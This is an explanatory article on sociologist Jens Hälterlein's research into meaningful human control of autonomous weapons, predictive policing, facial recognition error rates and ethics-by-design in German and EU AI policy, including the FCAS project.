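# Jens Hälterlein on AI security technologies and meaningful human control

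## Who is Jens Hälterlein, and how does he study security technology?

Jens Hälterlein is a German sociologist who studies security technologies, including video surveillance, policing software, facial recognition and weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). He is best known for his part in the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners and some governments want such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", which means that people should have real, informed control over the use of force and not just formally approve what a machine proposes. Hälterlein argues, partly in work with the media sociologist Jutta Weber, that this demand wrongly assumes that humans and machines are separate agents.

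### Career

According to his CV at the University of Freiburg, Hälterlein studied sociology, political science and philosophy in Jena from 1999 to 2005, including a year of European studies in Paris, and was a doctoral student in Jena from 2007 to 2010. His early writings, listed by Paderborn University, deal with organic food, asceticism, advertising and sustainable shopping. His 2015 book, *Die Regierung des Konsums* ("The Government of Consumption"), is part of the same line of work.

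Hälterlein came to security technology through research projects. From 2011 to 2013 he was a research assistant in Potsdam on MuViT, a project on the sociology of pattern recognition and video tracking. From 2013 to 2015 he worked at the Technical University of Berlin on VideoSense, a European Union project that sought ethical guidance and respect for privacy in automated video analysis, and he wrote its social impact assessment. About a decade later, he criticised similar efforts to join ethics to weapons technology. He then worked in Freiburg on networks of volunteer helpers in disasters (2016 to 2019) and in Hagen on AI systems as "virtual citizens" (2019 to 2020). He returned to Freiburg and led a project on AI and civil security, funded by the Fritz Thyssen Foundation. His studies of crime prediction and facial recognition date from the early 2020s, and his first publication on autonomous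 weapons appeared in 2023.

By then he was at Paderborn University, in a research network called MEHUCO, short for "Meaningful Human Control. Autonomous Weapon Systems between Regulation and Reflection". Weber leads it. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research gave the first phase, from April 2022 to March 2026, about 2.25 million euros. The partners are the universities of Bonn, Hamburg and Hanover and the Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Wolfenbüttel, and their researchers come from robotics, computer science, law, sociology and media studies.

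When Paderborn University announced the network, Weber said it wanted to move beyond a debate that looks for the capacity to act in either the human or the machine. She argued that software already contains norms and choices of category, so it suggests some courses of action over others, and that the setting, the infrastructure and people's ideas about a machine also shape what it does in use. She therefore thought simple answers about who is responsible were impossible from the start. The network thus began with a position on the question, close to the one she and Hälterlein later argued for together.

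Paderborn studied drone swarms, which became Hälterlein's main example, while the University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* project studied the interfaces between operators and weapons. The Bonn researchers complained that people who call for "meaningful" control often leave the criteria vague. The network also aimed to reach the public through a documentary film and "walkshops" for politicians, and to include non-Western views through fellowships for researchers from the Global South. In May 2024 it hosted four of these researchers, from Nigeria, Zimbabwe, India and Brazil, for several days of joint work, as Paderborn University reported later that year. One of them, Ishmael Bhila, stayed to write a doctorate with Weber. Weber and Hälterlein also ran an international conference on "Imaginations of Autonomy" in May 2024.

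MEHUCO is now in a second phase, which Paderborn University's *Mediensoziologie* page dates from April 2026 to March 2028. It is uncertain whether Hälterlein still belongs to the project. Paderborn University's *Staff at the Department of Media Studies* listed him as a research associate in April 2025, and an article he published on 20 October 2025 gives the same department as his address. By October 2026 his name was missing from the media sociology team page. This is weak evidence that he has left, because Weber's name was missing too, and the University of Klagenfurt's *The AI-Military Complex*, an announcement of a lecture in April 2026, still places her at Paderborn. His last confirmed post was at Paderborn in October 2025.

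### How he works

Hälterlein mostly studies documents. For the 2025 article *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, he read reports by think tanks and NGOs, statements by arms manufacturers, defence news, military strategy papers and directives, and engineering articles on swarm robotics. All of this material was public, and most of it concerned the United States. He examines what the writers of such texts assume about people and machines, including who decides and who only carries out decisions, what users can understand, and which future seems inevitable. At least eleven states had announced military swarm programmes by 2021, so he had many claims about the technology's future to study. Scholars call a shared picture of a desirable technological future an "imaginary", and they study imaginaries because these can guide policy, funding and design long before anyone has a working machine.

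He analyses screen displays in the same way. *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* (Hälterlein and Weber, 2024) examines a screenshot from a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of crewed aircraft, drones and shared data. The software marks a vehicle as a Russian air-defence system, with a probability of 83 percent, and puts red squares around its "cannon" and its "radar". Buttons let the user edit, review or investigate the result. Hälterlein and Weber go through these elements one by one and ask what an operator would have to know to understand the suggestion, and how long that would take.

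A method like this is good at revealing what planners and engineers assume. It is much weaker at showing what a tired crew does with such a screen at night, so the two authors draw on other people's research for that, chiefly psychological studies of how users treat automated advice.

The questions come from science and technology studies, the field that studies how technologies and societies shape each other. Its practitioners doubt that a technology is ever neutral. Designers build expectations about the user into a device, which the sociologist Madeleine Akrich called its "script". For example, whoever decides which buttons appear beside a suggested target partly determines what the operator can do about it. Users then improvise, find workarounds and change how the device works in practice.

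Hälterlein and Weber take their central concept, the human-machine assemblage, from this field. The term describes people, software, data and devices as one changing whole, with the capacity to act belonging to that whole rather than to any single part. They trace the idea to feminist scholars of the 1980s, above all Lucy Suchman, who studied how people deal with interactive machines, and Donna Haraway, whose "Cyborg Manifesto" argued against a firm line between organism and machine. On this view, it is a mistake to ask how autonomous a drone or its operator is, as if each had autonomy separately.

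Drone warfare, one of their cases, illustrates this. Before a strike, software searches communications and other data for patterns, facial recognition and video tracking follow a person, satellite links transmit the images, and analysts and officers act on what they receive. Somewhere along this chain, a man is labeled a "central node" in a terrorist network and then becomes a target. No single answer to the question of who picked him is adequate, because the officer who gave the order relied on information that machines had already assembled using other people's categories.

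Hälterlein and Weber call the relation between humans and machines reciprocal but asymmetrical. A machine can respond only within the frame of its programming, and it registers very little of what its user is doing. Suchman described the machine as following the user "through a very small keyhole". The relation also changes over time, especially with machine learning, as use and new data alter the software and the software alters its users' habits. Hälterlein and Weber treat the question of who is responsible, if nobody in the assemblage acts alone, as an open problem. They want to keep both human accountability and the idea of the assemblage, but admit that it is unclear how.

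Hälterlein's other main source is Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher and historian of power. Foucault used "government" to mean any attempt to shape how people act, including how they govern themselves. For example, a state can forbid a product, but it can also encourage shoppers to see themselves as responsible consumers who monitor their own purchases. Hälterlein applied this idea to consumption in his 2015 book, and a short 2016 text is titled *Regiere dich selbst* ("Govern yourself"). He returns to responsibility as a way of governing people in his work on German AI strategy and on ethical design in weapons projects.

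In the swarm article he uses a related concept of Foucault's, biopolitics, a form of power that manages the life of populations rather than issuing laws and threatening punishment as a sovereign would. Liberal governments, in this account, rely on processes that regulate themselves, so they must avoid steering them too much or too little. Hälterlein finds the same difficulty in military plans for swarms. Planners want the drones to organise themselves, as a flock of birds or a colony of ants does, because speed and adaptability depend on it. But self-organisation also leads swarms to do things that nobody predicted. Foucault was writing about human populations, and Hälterlein extends the idea to robots, drawing on others who had already applied biopolitics to the sciences of complex systems.

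### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which Hälterlein criticises, began as a response to British policy. Article 36, a British NGO named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced it in *Killer Robots*. The NGO published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

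A month earlier, a British minister had promised parliament that weapon systems would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack. According to the doctrine, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would then be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. Article 36 saw that the minister's promise could not rule this out. Some human always sets the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so requiring "human control" alone excludes next to nothing. Article 36 therefore added the word "meaningful".

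The NGO tied meaningful human control to three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why an object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements applied to each individual attack, so a weapon that made a series of attacks, each requiring a new assessment of target and context, would not meet them even if a human had launched it.

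By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) explain that states were more receptive to the phrase than to calls for a ban because it was easy to understand, was ambiguous enough to bridge opposed positions, and let diplomats avoid the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in its 2014 paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", and it was no longer clear whether humans were supposed to control the attack, the weapon system or only its critical functions.

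The definition that serves best as a standard comes from *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, by the American analysts Horowitz and Scharre (2015). They started from weapons already in use, because a standard that almost no past war could have met would be little help in identifying what is new about autonomy. A committee of robotics experts and other scholars had demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that no commander has had that since the catapult came into use. They counted it as human control when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They also counted the use of defensive systems, which at least 30 countries have, that shoot down incoming missiles without a human command for each shot.

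For the opposite case they borrowed a thought experiment. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without any idea of what is happening outside the room. From the contrast they derived three components:

1. Operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that what they do is lawful.
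3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The first two components are meant to keep a person legally accountable and morally responsible when an attack goes wrong. The third addresses the worry that a faulty autonomous weapon might strike many wrong targets before anyone could stop it. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control should be a new rule of war or a guide to obeying existing rules. Both versions separate the operator, who judges, from the weapon, which the operator uses. Hälterlein and Weber dispute this division.

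Diplomats have not agreed on this or any other definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box" in 2019, since even its supporters disagreed about what it entailed. In November 2026, Marxsen wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, an article on a German constitutional law blog, that the international debate still centred on human control and that the concept still needed to be defined more precisely.

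## What does he find when police use AI to predict crime and recognise faces?

Hälterlein studied police technology for about a decade before he began studying weapons. He argues that crime forecasting programs rest on different ideas of what counts as knowledge about crime, and that some programs leave officers unable to understand the forecasts they act on. On facial recognition, he argues that wrong matches and discrimination come from how people set up and use a system as well as from its software, so better software alone will not prevent them.

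These concerns go back to his research on "smart" CCTV in the MuViT project. Smart CCTV uses software to search camera images for patterns, such as a fight, a person lying on the ground or the face of someone banned from a shopping centre. In 2013 Hälterlein and the sociologist Norma Möllers published *Privacy Issues in Public Discourse*, a study of the German debate on this technology. *Intelligente Videoüberwachung* (Koch, Held and colleagues, 2015), a handbook to which both contributed, describes the project's analysis of German print media from 2006 to 2010. Writers presented automated surveillance as a remedy for everything from shoplifting to terrorism and took no interest in why people commit such offences. Critics raised data protection, but nobody in the material doubted that the technology would improve security or mentioned discrimination.

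The MuViT researchers also interviewed developers, who disagreed about the nature of crime. Some thought criminal behaviour was the same in every society and so was a problem a computer could solve. Others thought it depended on culture and situation, and doubted that software could capture much of it. Hälterlein's later work on crime forecasting is about the same disagreement.

### Three ways to forecast a crime

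To forecast burglaries, a police force gives a program its records of the type, place and time of past offences. The program divides the city into small areas, calculates the risk in each over the coming hours or days, and marks the riskiest on a map. Commanders then send patrols there. Whatever officers record on patrol goes into the next forecast, so more patrols in an area can lead to more records and a higher forecast, even if crime there has not risen. Other programs forecast which people will offend, as AlgorithmWatch's *Predictive Policing* explains.

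In *Epistemologies of predictive policing* (2021), his main study of the subject, Hälterlein distinguishes three approaches to calculating the risk of crime: mathematical social science, social physics and machine learning. He calls them epistemologies, which are accounts of what knowledge is and how people obtain it.

**Mathematical social science** starts from a theory of why people offend and turns it into rules or equations. The German burglary prediction program PRECOBS, for example, relies on the "near repeat" hypothesis from criminology that a professional burglar who has succeeded in one street knows the area and may well return within days. The program looks for recent burglaries that seem professional and raises an alert for the surrounding area. In this approach, knowledge is a general rule about offenders that the program applies to a particular case.

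**Social physics** borrows models from the natural sciences and treats crimes as events with regular patterns, whatever the offenders were thinking. The American program PredPol fits this description. Its mathematicians took their inspiration from a French seismologist's algorithm, according to Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and the model assumes that a burglary does the same for further burglaries. In simplified form:

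*expected crimes in an area = the area's usual rate + a boost from each recent crime, which fades with time*

The program uses police records to estimate the usual rate, the size of the boost and how fast the boost fades. Only the pattern in space and time counts as knowledge. The equation has no term for motives, poverty or opportunity.

In **machine learning**, a program searches for patterns in data. Hälterlein (2020) describes the procedure in an earlier article on forecasting security events. An algorithm builds a model from training data. Developers test the model on other data, adjust it until the forecasts are good enough, and then apply it to all the data they have. They don't need a hypothesis about offenders beforehand, and a correlation counts as knowledge if it improves the forecast.

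Hälterlein compares the three approaches on four points, including where their knowledge comes from. A program like PRECOBS confirms the standing of criminologists because its calculations are based on their theory. Social physics and machine learning give more weight to mathematicians and data scientists, who may know little about crime.

Each approach also directs police attention to some crimes and offenders and away from others. A rule about professional burglars does not help police predict fraud or domestic violence. In the 2020 article, Hälterlein attributes the appeal of machine learning to this limit. Systems with fixed rules can forecast burglary and car theft quite well, he writes, but no established theory yields a rule for terrorist attacks, cyberattacks on infrastructure or epidemics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, security agencies wanted to anticipate such events,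 and machine learning seemed to offer a way to find signs of them in the data without a theory.

He describes this as a promise and gives no case in which it came true. A good reason to doubt it is that terrorist attacks are rare, which is partly why they are hard to explain and also leaves a learning algorithm few examples to learn from.

His remaining two points are whether a forecast is meaningful, in the sense that a theory of crime can explain it, and whether the police can understand the system that produced it. A theory can explain to an officer why a near-repeat alert covers a particular street in a particular week, but a machine learning forecast may come without any such reason. Even specialists have trouble tracing how neural networks, the most powerful learning systems when he wrote in 2020, get from input to output. An officer can still judge whether a forecast is plausible and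 make the final decision, but Hälterlein argues that this opacity makes outside supervision harder and may weaken laws against discrimination, because nobody can show what a decision relied on.

The idea behind PredPol's equation is easy to explain, but the company kept the source code as a trade secret. A system can therefore be a black box to police either because its mathematics is too complex or because the supplier keeps it secret. Changing the contract would solve only the second problem.

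### Does the division still fit?

The three approaches are less distinct in practice than in Hälterlein's scheme. PredPol, for example, fits two of them. It uses an equation from seismology, and Benbouzid discusses it as part of a field that draws on machine learning. *Infrastructure shortcuts* calls predictive policing as a whole one of the first technologies based on machine learning that police used widely.

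Newer American software mixes the approaches further. Society and Space's *Policing and Incarceration* describes a shift from simpler predictive models to forecasts of "risk" that use data about bars, transit stops and mental health facilities. The choice of these places reflects a theory about what attracts crime, even where an algorithm works out how much each place matters. In *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden*, German researchers propose a simpler division of police software into two types, based on how understandable its forecasts are, with PRECOBS and another German program, SKALA, as examples. This distinction may be more useful to a police officer or a court.

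A more radical objection comes from the title of Lally (2021), *'It makes almost no difference which algorithm you use'*. All these programs assume that crime follows patterns and that past records reveal them. If different algorithms send patrols to much the same streets, the choice of epistemology matters less for the people who live there than Hälterlein suggests. It would still affect whether anyone could explain to them why the patrols came. His scheme is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a program than for classifying the programs in use in 2026.

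The market has also changed since he wrote. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020 after a decade, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. Critics complained about racial bias and civil liberties. It is also unclear how well the programs worked. When the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated PRECOBS in 2017, it could draw hardly any robust conclusions about whether the forecasts had reduced burglary.

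Defenders make more modest claims than those in the early advertising. The police officers whom the MuViT team interviewed about smart CCTV wanted at most an assistant, and insisted that their own experience would remain decisive. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that software replaces judgement, but a weaker one to Hälterlein's point about understanding, because officers can hardly weigh a forecast against their experience if they don't know what it is based on.

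### Facial recognition and the choice of threshold

Facial recognition software turns a face into a series of numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. Hälterlein (2023) discusses two techniques for this in *Facial Recognition in Law Enforcement*. The older one, "eigenfaces", describes each face as a mixture of standard face patterns. The newer one trains convolutional neural networks on many images to learn which features distinguish one person from another. Both produce only a degree of similarity, so a match is never certain.

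Someone must therefore decide how similar two faces have to be before the system reports a match. Hälterlein examines this decision threshold in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung*, an April 2024 article in the German civil liberties journal CILIP. A low threshold makes the system report more people who merely look like a wanted person, while a high one makes it miss more of the people the police are looking for. He calls the choice arbitrary, which is too strong, since he also writes that operators choose what they consider appropriate for the purpose. But people will still have to make this choice however much the software improves.

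An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold affects the results. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are wanted. At a low threshold, the system recognises 95 percent of the wanted people and wrongly reports 1 percent of everyone else. At a high threshold, it recognises 70 percent of the wanted people and wrongly reports 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
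|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | about 1,000 | about 2% |
| High | 14 | 6 | about 100 | about 12% |

The lower threshold finds five more wanted people but also produces about 900 more false alarms. Even at the high threshold, the system wrongly flags only about one innocent passer-by in a thousand, but roughly seven out of eight alarms concern the wrong person because almost everyone who walks past is innocent. For half the alarms to be correct at that threshold, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 7,000.

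The same arithmetic explains a dispute in London, where the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from the University of Essex evaluated the trials, and Hälterlein reports their figures in CILIP. The system flagged 42 passers-by, but officers in the control room rejected 16 of the matches as not credible. Police eventually stopped 22 people, only eight of whom the system had identified correctly. The police called the rate of false alarms "tiny" because they divided the errors by the many thousands of faces the cameras had scanned, while critics divided them by the number of people stopped. Both calculations are correct, but the critics' figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust an alarm.

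Hälterlein's use of a German trial is less careful. In 2017 and 2018 the Federal Police tested three systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station without deciding in advance what would count as a good result. They then reported an accuracy of 80 percent and declared the systems ready for use. Hälterlein fairly objects that the individual systems had hit rates of only 12 to 65.8 percent, and that only a combination of all three did better. But he also infers from the 80 percent that the systems would produce a barely tolerable number of false alarms among thousands of faces a day, when that figure is the share of participants the systems recognised. The Austrian newspaper Kurier puts the rate at which they wrongly reported other people at 0.1 percent, which would mean some 179 false alarms a day among about 179,000 travellers. His conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the number he used.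 Not every false alarm would lead to a police check if officers first looked at the images, as they did in London.

Defenders can also point to how much the technology has improved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested facial recognition algorithms since 2000. In 2010 the best of them identified 92 percent of people in police photographs from a database of 1.6 million images. By 2018 NIST was reporting accuracy above 99 percent for widely installed systems, according to *Facial Recognition Technology*. Hälterlein accepts that performance in such tests has risen greatly, but maintains that little has changed outside the laboratory. His evidence is the London and Berlin trials, the later of which ended in 2019. They show that good test results did not carry over to the street at that time, but not how a system bought in 2024 or 2026 performs there. A large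 enough fall in false alarms would change the results in the table.

### "Technological solutionism"

Hälterlein's case for a ban rests on more than accuracy. NIST also found that the algorithms made more errors with faces classed as female, African American or Asian, and the most errors where these categories overlapped. Hälterlein blames training data in which white men were heavily overrepresented. He describes the usual remedy, a more balanced set of images, as "technological solutionism", the belief that new technology will solve even a largely social problem.

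He gives three reasons for his scepticism. First, to balance a set of images, people must sort the faces by "race" and gender, which treats contested social categories as biological facts and builds them into the system. Second, a fair system would still operate in an unfair society. He reports that Indian police retrained algorithms with pictures of Bollywood actors, because systems trained on mostly white faces worked badly in India, and then used the retrained algorithms to watch Muslim minorities. Third, he fears that voluntary promises of fairer data will weaken the demand for binding law, an argument he later applied to weapons.

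The Indian case is Hälterlein's best evidence, because the discrimination continued even after the technical correction worked. But it does not show that such corrections are useless. If a system confuses Black women with one another more often than it confuses white men, the police will wrongly stop more Black women, and better training data can reduce that harm. The argument about categories is weaker still, because nobody could have discovered the unequal error rates he cites without sorting faces into groups.

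More moderate critics want to allow facial recognition only if a specially trained person assesses each result before the police act on it. Hälterlein doubts that this is enough, because people tend to trust the systems' results. The London figures give him some support, since officers rejected 16 matches but most of the people they then stopped were still the wrong ones. He concludes that only an extensive ban would protect citizens. That conclusion is easiest to defend for live surveillance of crowds, where nearly everyone scanned is innocent. He says much less about detectives who compare one photograph of a suspect with a police database and have time to check the result.

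German police have searched their databases for the faces of unknown suspects since 2008, according to JGU Mainz's (2025) announcement of a lecture by the jurist Johanna Hahn. Hahn argues in *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung* that the practice has no legal basis. Germany's data protection authorities stressed the high legal hurdles for facial recognition in September 2024, and Saxony's commissioner has asked the police not to apply for such measures and the courts not to order them, according to Medienservice Sachsen. EU law permits live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and since February 2025 has banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. A German bill would nevertheless let investigators compare faces with databases of billions of images. It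 was still a draft in March 2026, when Verfassungsblog's *Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch* (2026) criticised it for not specifying which data the police may use, how reliable the systems must be and who has to check the matches.

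## Why does he object to governing AI through ethical design and personal responsibility?

Hälterlein objects because he thinks this way of governing AI relies on promises instead of enforceable rules, and holds individuals responsible for machines they cannot fully understand. He developed the argument in studies of German and European AI policy. He then applied it to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), where mistakes can kill people, and concluded that autonomous weapons need binding law or even a ban.

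### "AI Made in Germany"

The German government adopted its national AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI Made in Germany" and updated it in 2020. According to the OECD, Germany was among the first countries to have such a strategy and wanted both economic growth and responsible, trustworthy AI. In *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hälterlein described the German approach as "ordoliberal".

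Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic thought. Its central idea, as Schneider (2022) summarises it in *Germany’s Industrial strategy 2030, EU competition policy*, is that a strong state sets the rules of the economy and uses strict antitrust law to prevent concentrations of market power, but does not interfere directly in competition or choose which companies win.

In Hälterlein's reading, Germany deals with most risks of civilian AI through soft law, such as voluntary codes and guidelines. It also relies on "ethics by design", where developers build ethical and legal requirements into a system from the start. Public authorities would have to certify only high-risk systems, and the state would restrict or ban only those with very high risks.

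Parts of the strategy fit the ordoliberal description well. The government planned to adapt the law, support technical standards and make more data available, all of which affect the conditions under which companies compete. It also promised about 3 billion euros up to 2025 and at least 100 new professorships. An ordoliberal could accept public money for research, since it need not favour any particular company. The wider purpose is harder to explain, because an ordoliberal state does not usually help one side compete. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), describes German and European support for AI as "active" industrial policy, meant to help Europe catch up in a field that large foreign technology companies dominate.

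German industrial policy has moved in the same direction. Schneider reports that in 2010 the government still wanted to leave technological development to the market and warned against the state "appointing artificial winners". But in early 2019 the economics ministry's National Industrial Strategy 2030 proposed promoting "game changer" technologies, building national and European "champions" and keeping foreign buyers away from important technology firms. Business associations fiercely opposed the plan and the ministry toned it down. Schneider argues that the plan was still more than one minister's mistake, because large exporters had begun to want protection from the rivalry between the United States and China.

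This makes "ordoliberal" a doubtful label for how Germany promotes AI. It weakens Hälterlein's point about risk less, since a government can subsidise AI companies heavily and still let them write their own codes of conduct. But the label is a problem there too, because ordoliberals want strict rules and a state strong enough to enforce them. They therefore have reasons to distrust voluntary codes, and someone who accepted Hälterlein's criticism of soft law could reasonably ask for more ordoliberalism.

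### Trust as a European product

In *Technological Expectations and the Making of Europe*, Hälterlein (2022) makes the related argument that the promise of nuclear energy, security technology and AI helped to justify European institutions and programmes. The European Commission rejected both the American model, in which big technology companies led AI development, and the Chinese model, in which the state did, and offered "human-centric AI" as an alternative. European AI was meant to be trustworthy, which would give European companies an advantage because people would be more willing to use their products.

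Hälterlein calls this "acceptance politics". He thinks the Commission also hoped to restore trust in the EU itself, when many citizens worried about surveillance. He traces the method to EU security research, where the Commission treated a possible violation of rights partly as a commercial risk, because the investment would be wasted if the public rejected the product. Researchers therefore assessed a technology's effects on society early, and developers turned the concerns into technical requirements, chiefly for privacy. Hälterlein had written such an assessment himself, for VideoSense.

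Ethics by design extends the procedure from privacy to other principles, such as fairness and transparency. The Commission's expert group on AI, which published its guidelines in April 2019, wanted "precise and explicit links" between each principle and the decisions of the engineers. For civilian AI, however, this was only one part of the plan. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, as Hälterlein describes it, sorted systems by risk:

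| Type of AI system | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|
| Low or minimal risk | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| High risk | Assessment and certification before sale |
| Unacceptable risk, such as general social scoring | Prohibition |
| Exclusively military | Outside the law altogether |

Hälterlein accepted in 2022 that "hard" law remained an essential part of the EU's approach. In 2025 he wrote that both the EU and Germany governed the risks of civilian AI mainly through soft law. That description is fair for the many low-risk systems but overstated for the dangerous ones, especially since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, describe the current arrangement as a mix of the binding Act and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and see a structural tension between the two.

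The last row of the table, the military exemption, matters most for his later work. Hälterlein attributes the exemption to disagreement among member states, some of which wanted to ban autonomous weapons while others preferred to do nothing. Germany also left weapons out of its AI strategy and referred to a military strategy it had not yet written. As a result, software that proposes missile targets does not need the official assessment that software for sorting job applications may need.

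In a 2025 book chapter on FCAS, Hälterlein argues that the project's ethical advisers rely on the same instruments that the civilian strategies reserve for low-risk applications. This is his best argument about AI policy, and it holds whether or not one calls the policy ordoliberal. It needs qualifying, though, because the laws of war bind armed forces whatever technology they use, and many states, including Germany, must review new weapons for legality. But there is no binding law written for AI weapons, with specific duties about design, testing and human control.

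### What FCAS was meant to be

When Hälterlein wrote, FCAS was a joint project of Germany, France and Spain, with Belgium as an observer. The partners wanted it to become the core of Europe's air forces from about 2040. They planned a new crewed fighter and "remote carriers", drones with sensors or weapons. A "combat cloud" would link these to each other and to existing aircraft such as the Eurofighter. AI would let the drones fly partly on their own. It would also analyse the data in the cloud and suggest what to do, so crews could observe, decide and act faster than their opponents.

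The crewed fighter was in trouble by 2025, when the French manufacturer Dassault and its partner Airbus were publicly disputing who should lead the work. Hälterlein's argument depends very little on that aircraft, because it concerns the software that identifies targets and the division of responsibility between software and crew. An air force could use similar software with other planes.

In 2019 the Fraunhofer research institute FKIE and Airbus Defence and Space set up a working group on responsible technology for FCAS. It brings together the German defence and foreign ministries, academics, think tanks and church institutions. Hälterlein found no other institution within FCAS for discussing ethics, and this one was purely German although it claimed to address the whole project. He studied the texts on its website, which he notes do not necessarily represent every member's views. Hardly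 any of the texts questioned whether FCAS should include autonomous weapons.

### Koch's "accountable responsibility"

The group's most important theorist is Wolfgang Koch, a professor of computer science in Bonn and the lead scientist at FKIE. He begins by arguing that an air force without a high degree of automation would be useless, because future opponents will act faster, battles will be more complex, and sensors will supply far more data than a crew could read.

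Koch thinks AI can give people more control in this situation. He distinguishes two kinds of machine. "Cognitive" machines turn data into a picture of the situation that helps a person understand it. "Volitive" machines carry out the person's decision by translating it into long sequences of commands for aircraft, sensors and weapons. Both remain tools, because in Koch's view only a person has the free will that responsibility requires.

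Koch therefore proposes a new standard, "accountable responsibility", under which a system's designers must guarantee that "always a distinct 'somebody' is responsible" for what it does. He considers this more fundamental than meaningful human control, which he takes to mean that a pilot either takes part in every process or watches all of them continuously. He would permit automated decisions provided that humans have set the legal and ethical rules in advance and the operator can judge whether those rules suit the situation. For instance, the rules might allow software to propose attacks on air-defence vehicles, but the operator would have to notice if one was parked beside a hospital.

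Koch is partly replacing a demand for constant supervision that few people had made. Horowitz and Scharre, for example, did not require it, and their definition of meaningful human control is close to Koch's conditions. The change in wording still matters to Hälterlein because critics had used the term "meaningful human control" to argue against more automation. Koch's standard lets its promoters present more automation as more human control.

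Not everyone around the working group followed Koch. In 2021 a group of Airbus engineers applied the EU expert group's 131-question checklist for trustworthy AI to several possible uses of AI in FCAS. They kept the term "meaningful human control" and said designers still had to define it and build it in at the crucial points, with adjustments for each mission and its rules of engagement. They also acknowledged a trade-off between human intervention and operational efficiency, which Hälterlein argues the project never resolved.

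### Training the soldier and shaping the machine

Koch relies partly on *Innere Führung* ("inner leadership") to make operators the critical, responsible people that his standard requires. This has been the leadership philosophy of the German armed forces since the 1950s, and it commits soldiers to liberal moral standards and to defending the democratic constitution. It goes together with a German tradition of command in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates largely choose the means. This style of command only works if soldiers think for themselves and know the limits of obedience.

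Wolf von Baudissin, one of the founders of *Innere Führung*, had already applied it to technology. He argued in 1969 that highly technical warfare spreads responsibility to many lower ranks, so training should make soldiers experience the consequences of what they do and fail to do. Koch extends this to AI and wants soldiers to acquire a "digital ethos". He sees a danger that they will simply obey the machine's output or refuse to take responsibility for it.

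The other part of Koch's answer is to design machines that keep their users alert and show them how a result came about, so that people weigh a recommendation instead of confirming it on trust. The working group's Ethical AI Demonstrator, whose screen Hälterlein and Weber analysed, was meant to help engineers find such a design and could also serve as a training simulator.

Hälterlein calls both approaches neoliberal in Foucault's sense, meaning that the state shifts tasks to individuals and gets them to manage themselves, as responsible shoppers do. *Innere Führung*, on his account, makes the operator responsible in the same way. Ethics by design works on the operator's surroundings, as a city does when it puts up cameras to make burglary less attractive. In both cases the authorities influence behaviour indirectly, without prohibiting anything.

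"Neoliberal" is confusing next to "ordoliberal" because scholars disagree about how the two relate. Gareth Dale of Brunel University distinguishes two readings. One groups ordoliberalism with neoliberalism, against nineteenth-century liberalism, while the other contrasts them and treats neoliberalism as a belief in unregulated markets. Foucault grouped them together, and Hälterlein follows him, so for Hälterlein the German AI strategy can be both. "Ordoliberal" describes how the state orders the market for AI, and "neoliberal" is the wider term, which also covers how institutions get soldiers or consumers to govern themselves.

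I find the label least convincing where he applies it to *Innere Führung*.

German reformers developed the idea after the Nazi dictatorship to keep soldiers from obeying criminal orders. Courts have also long held soldiers personally responsible for war crimes. Neither practice comes from economic thinking. His objection works better without the label, as the claim that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a decision they had no real chance to understand.

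Koch also demands that operators understand what they authorise, but he and Hälterlein disagree about whether training and design can achieve this. Hälterlein concludes from the demonstrator that an operator who checks every suggestion loses the advantage of speed, while one who skips the checks has to trust the system. He thinks accountable responsibility is possible at most in simple, unambiguous combat situations, where the software would add little.

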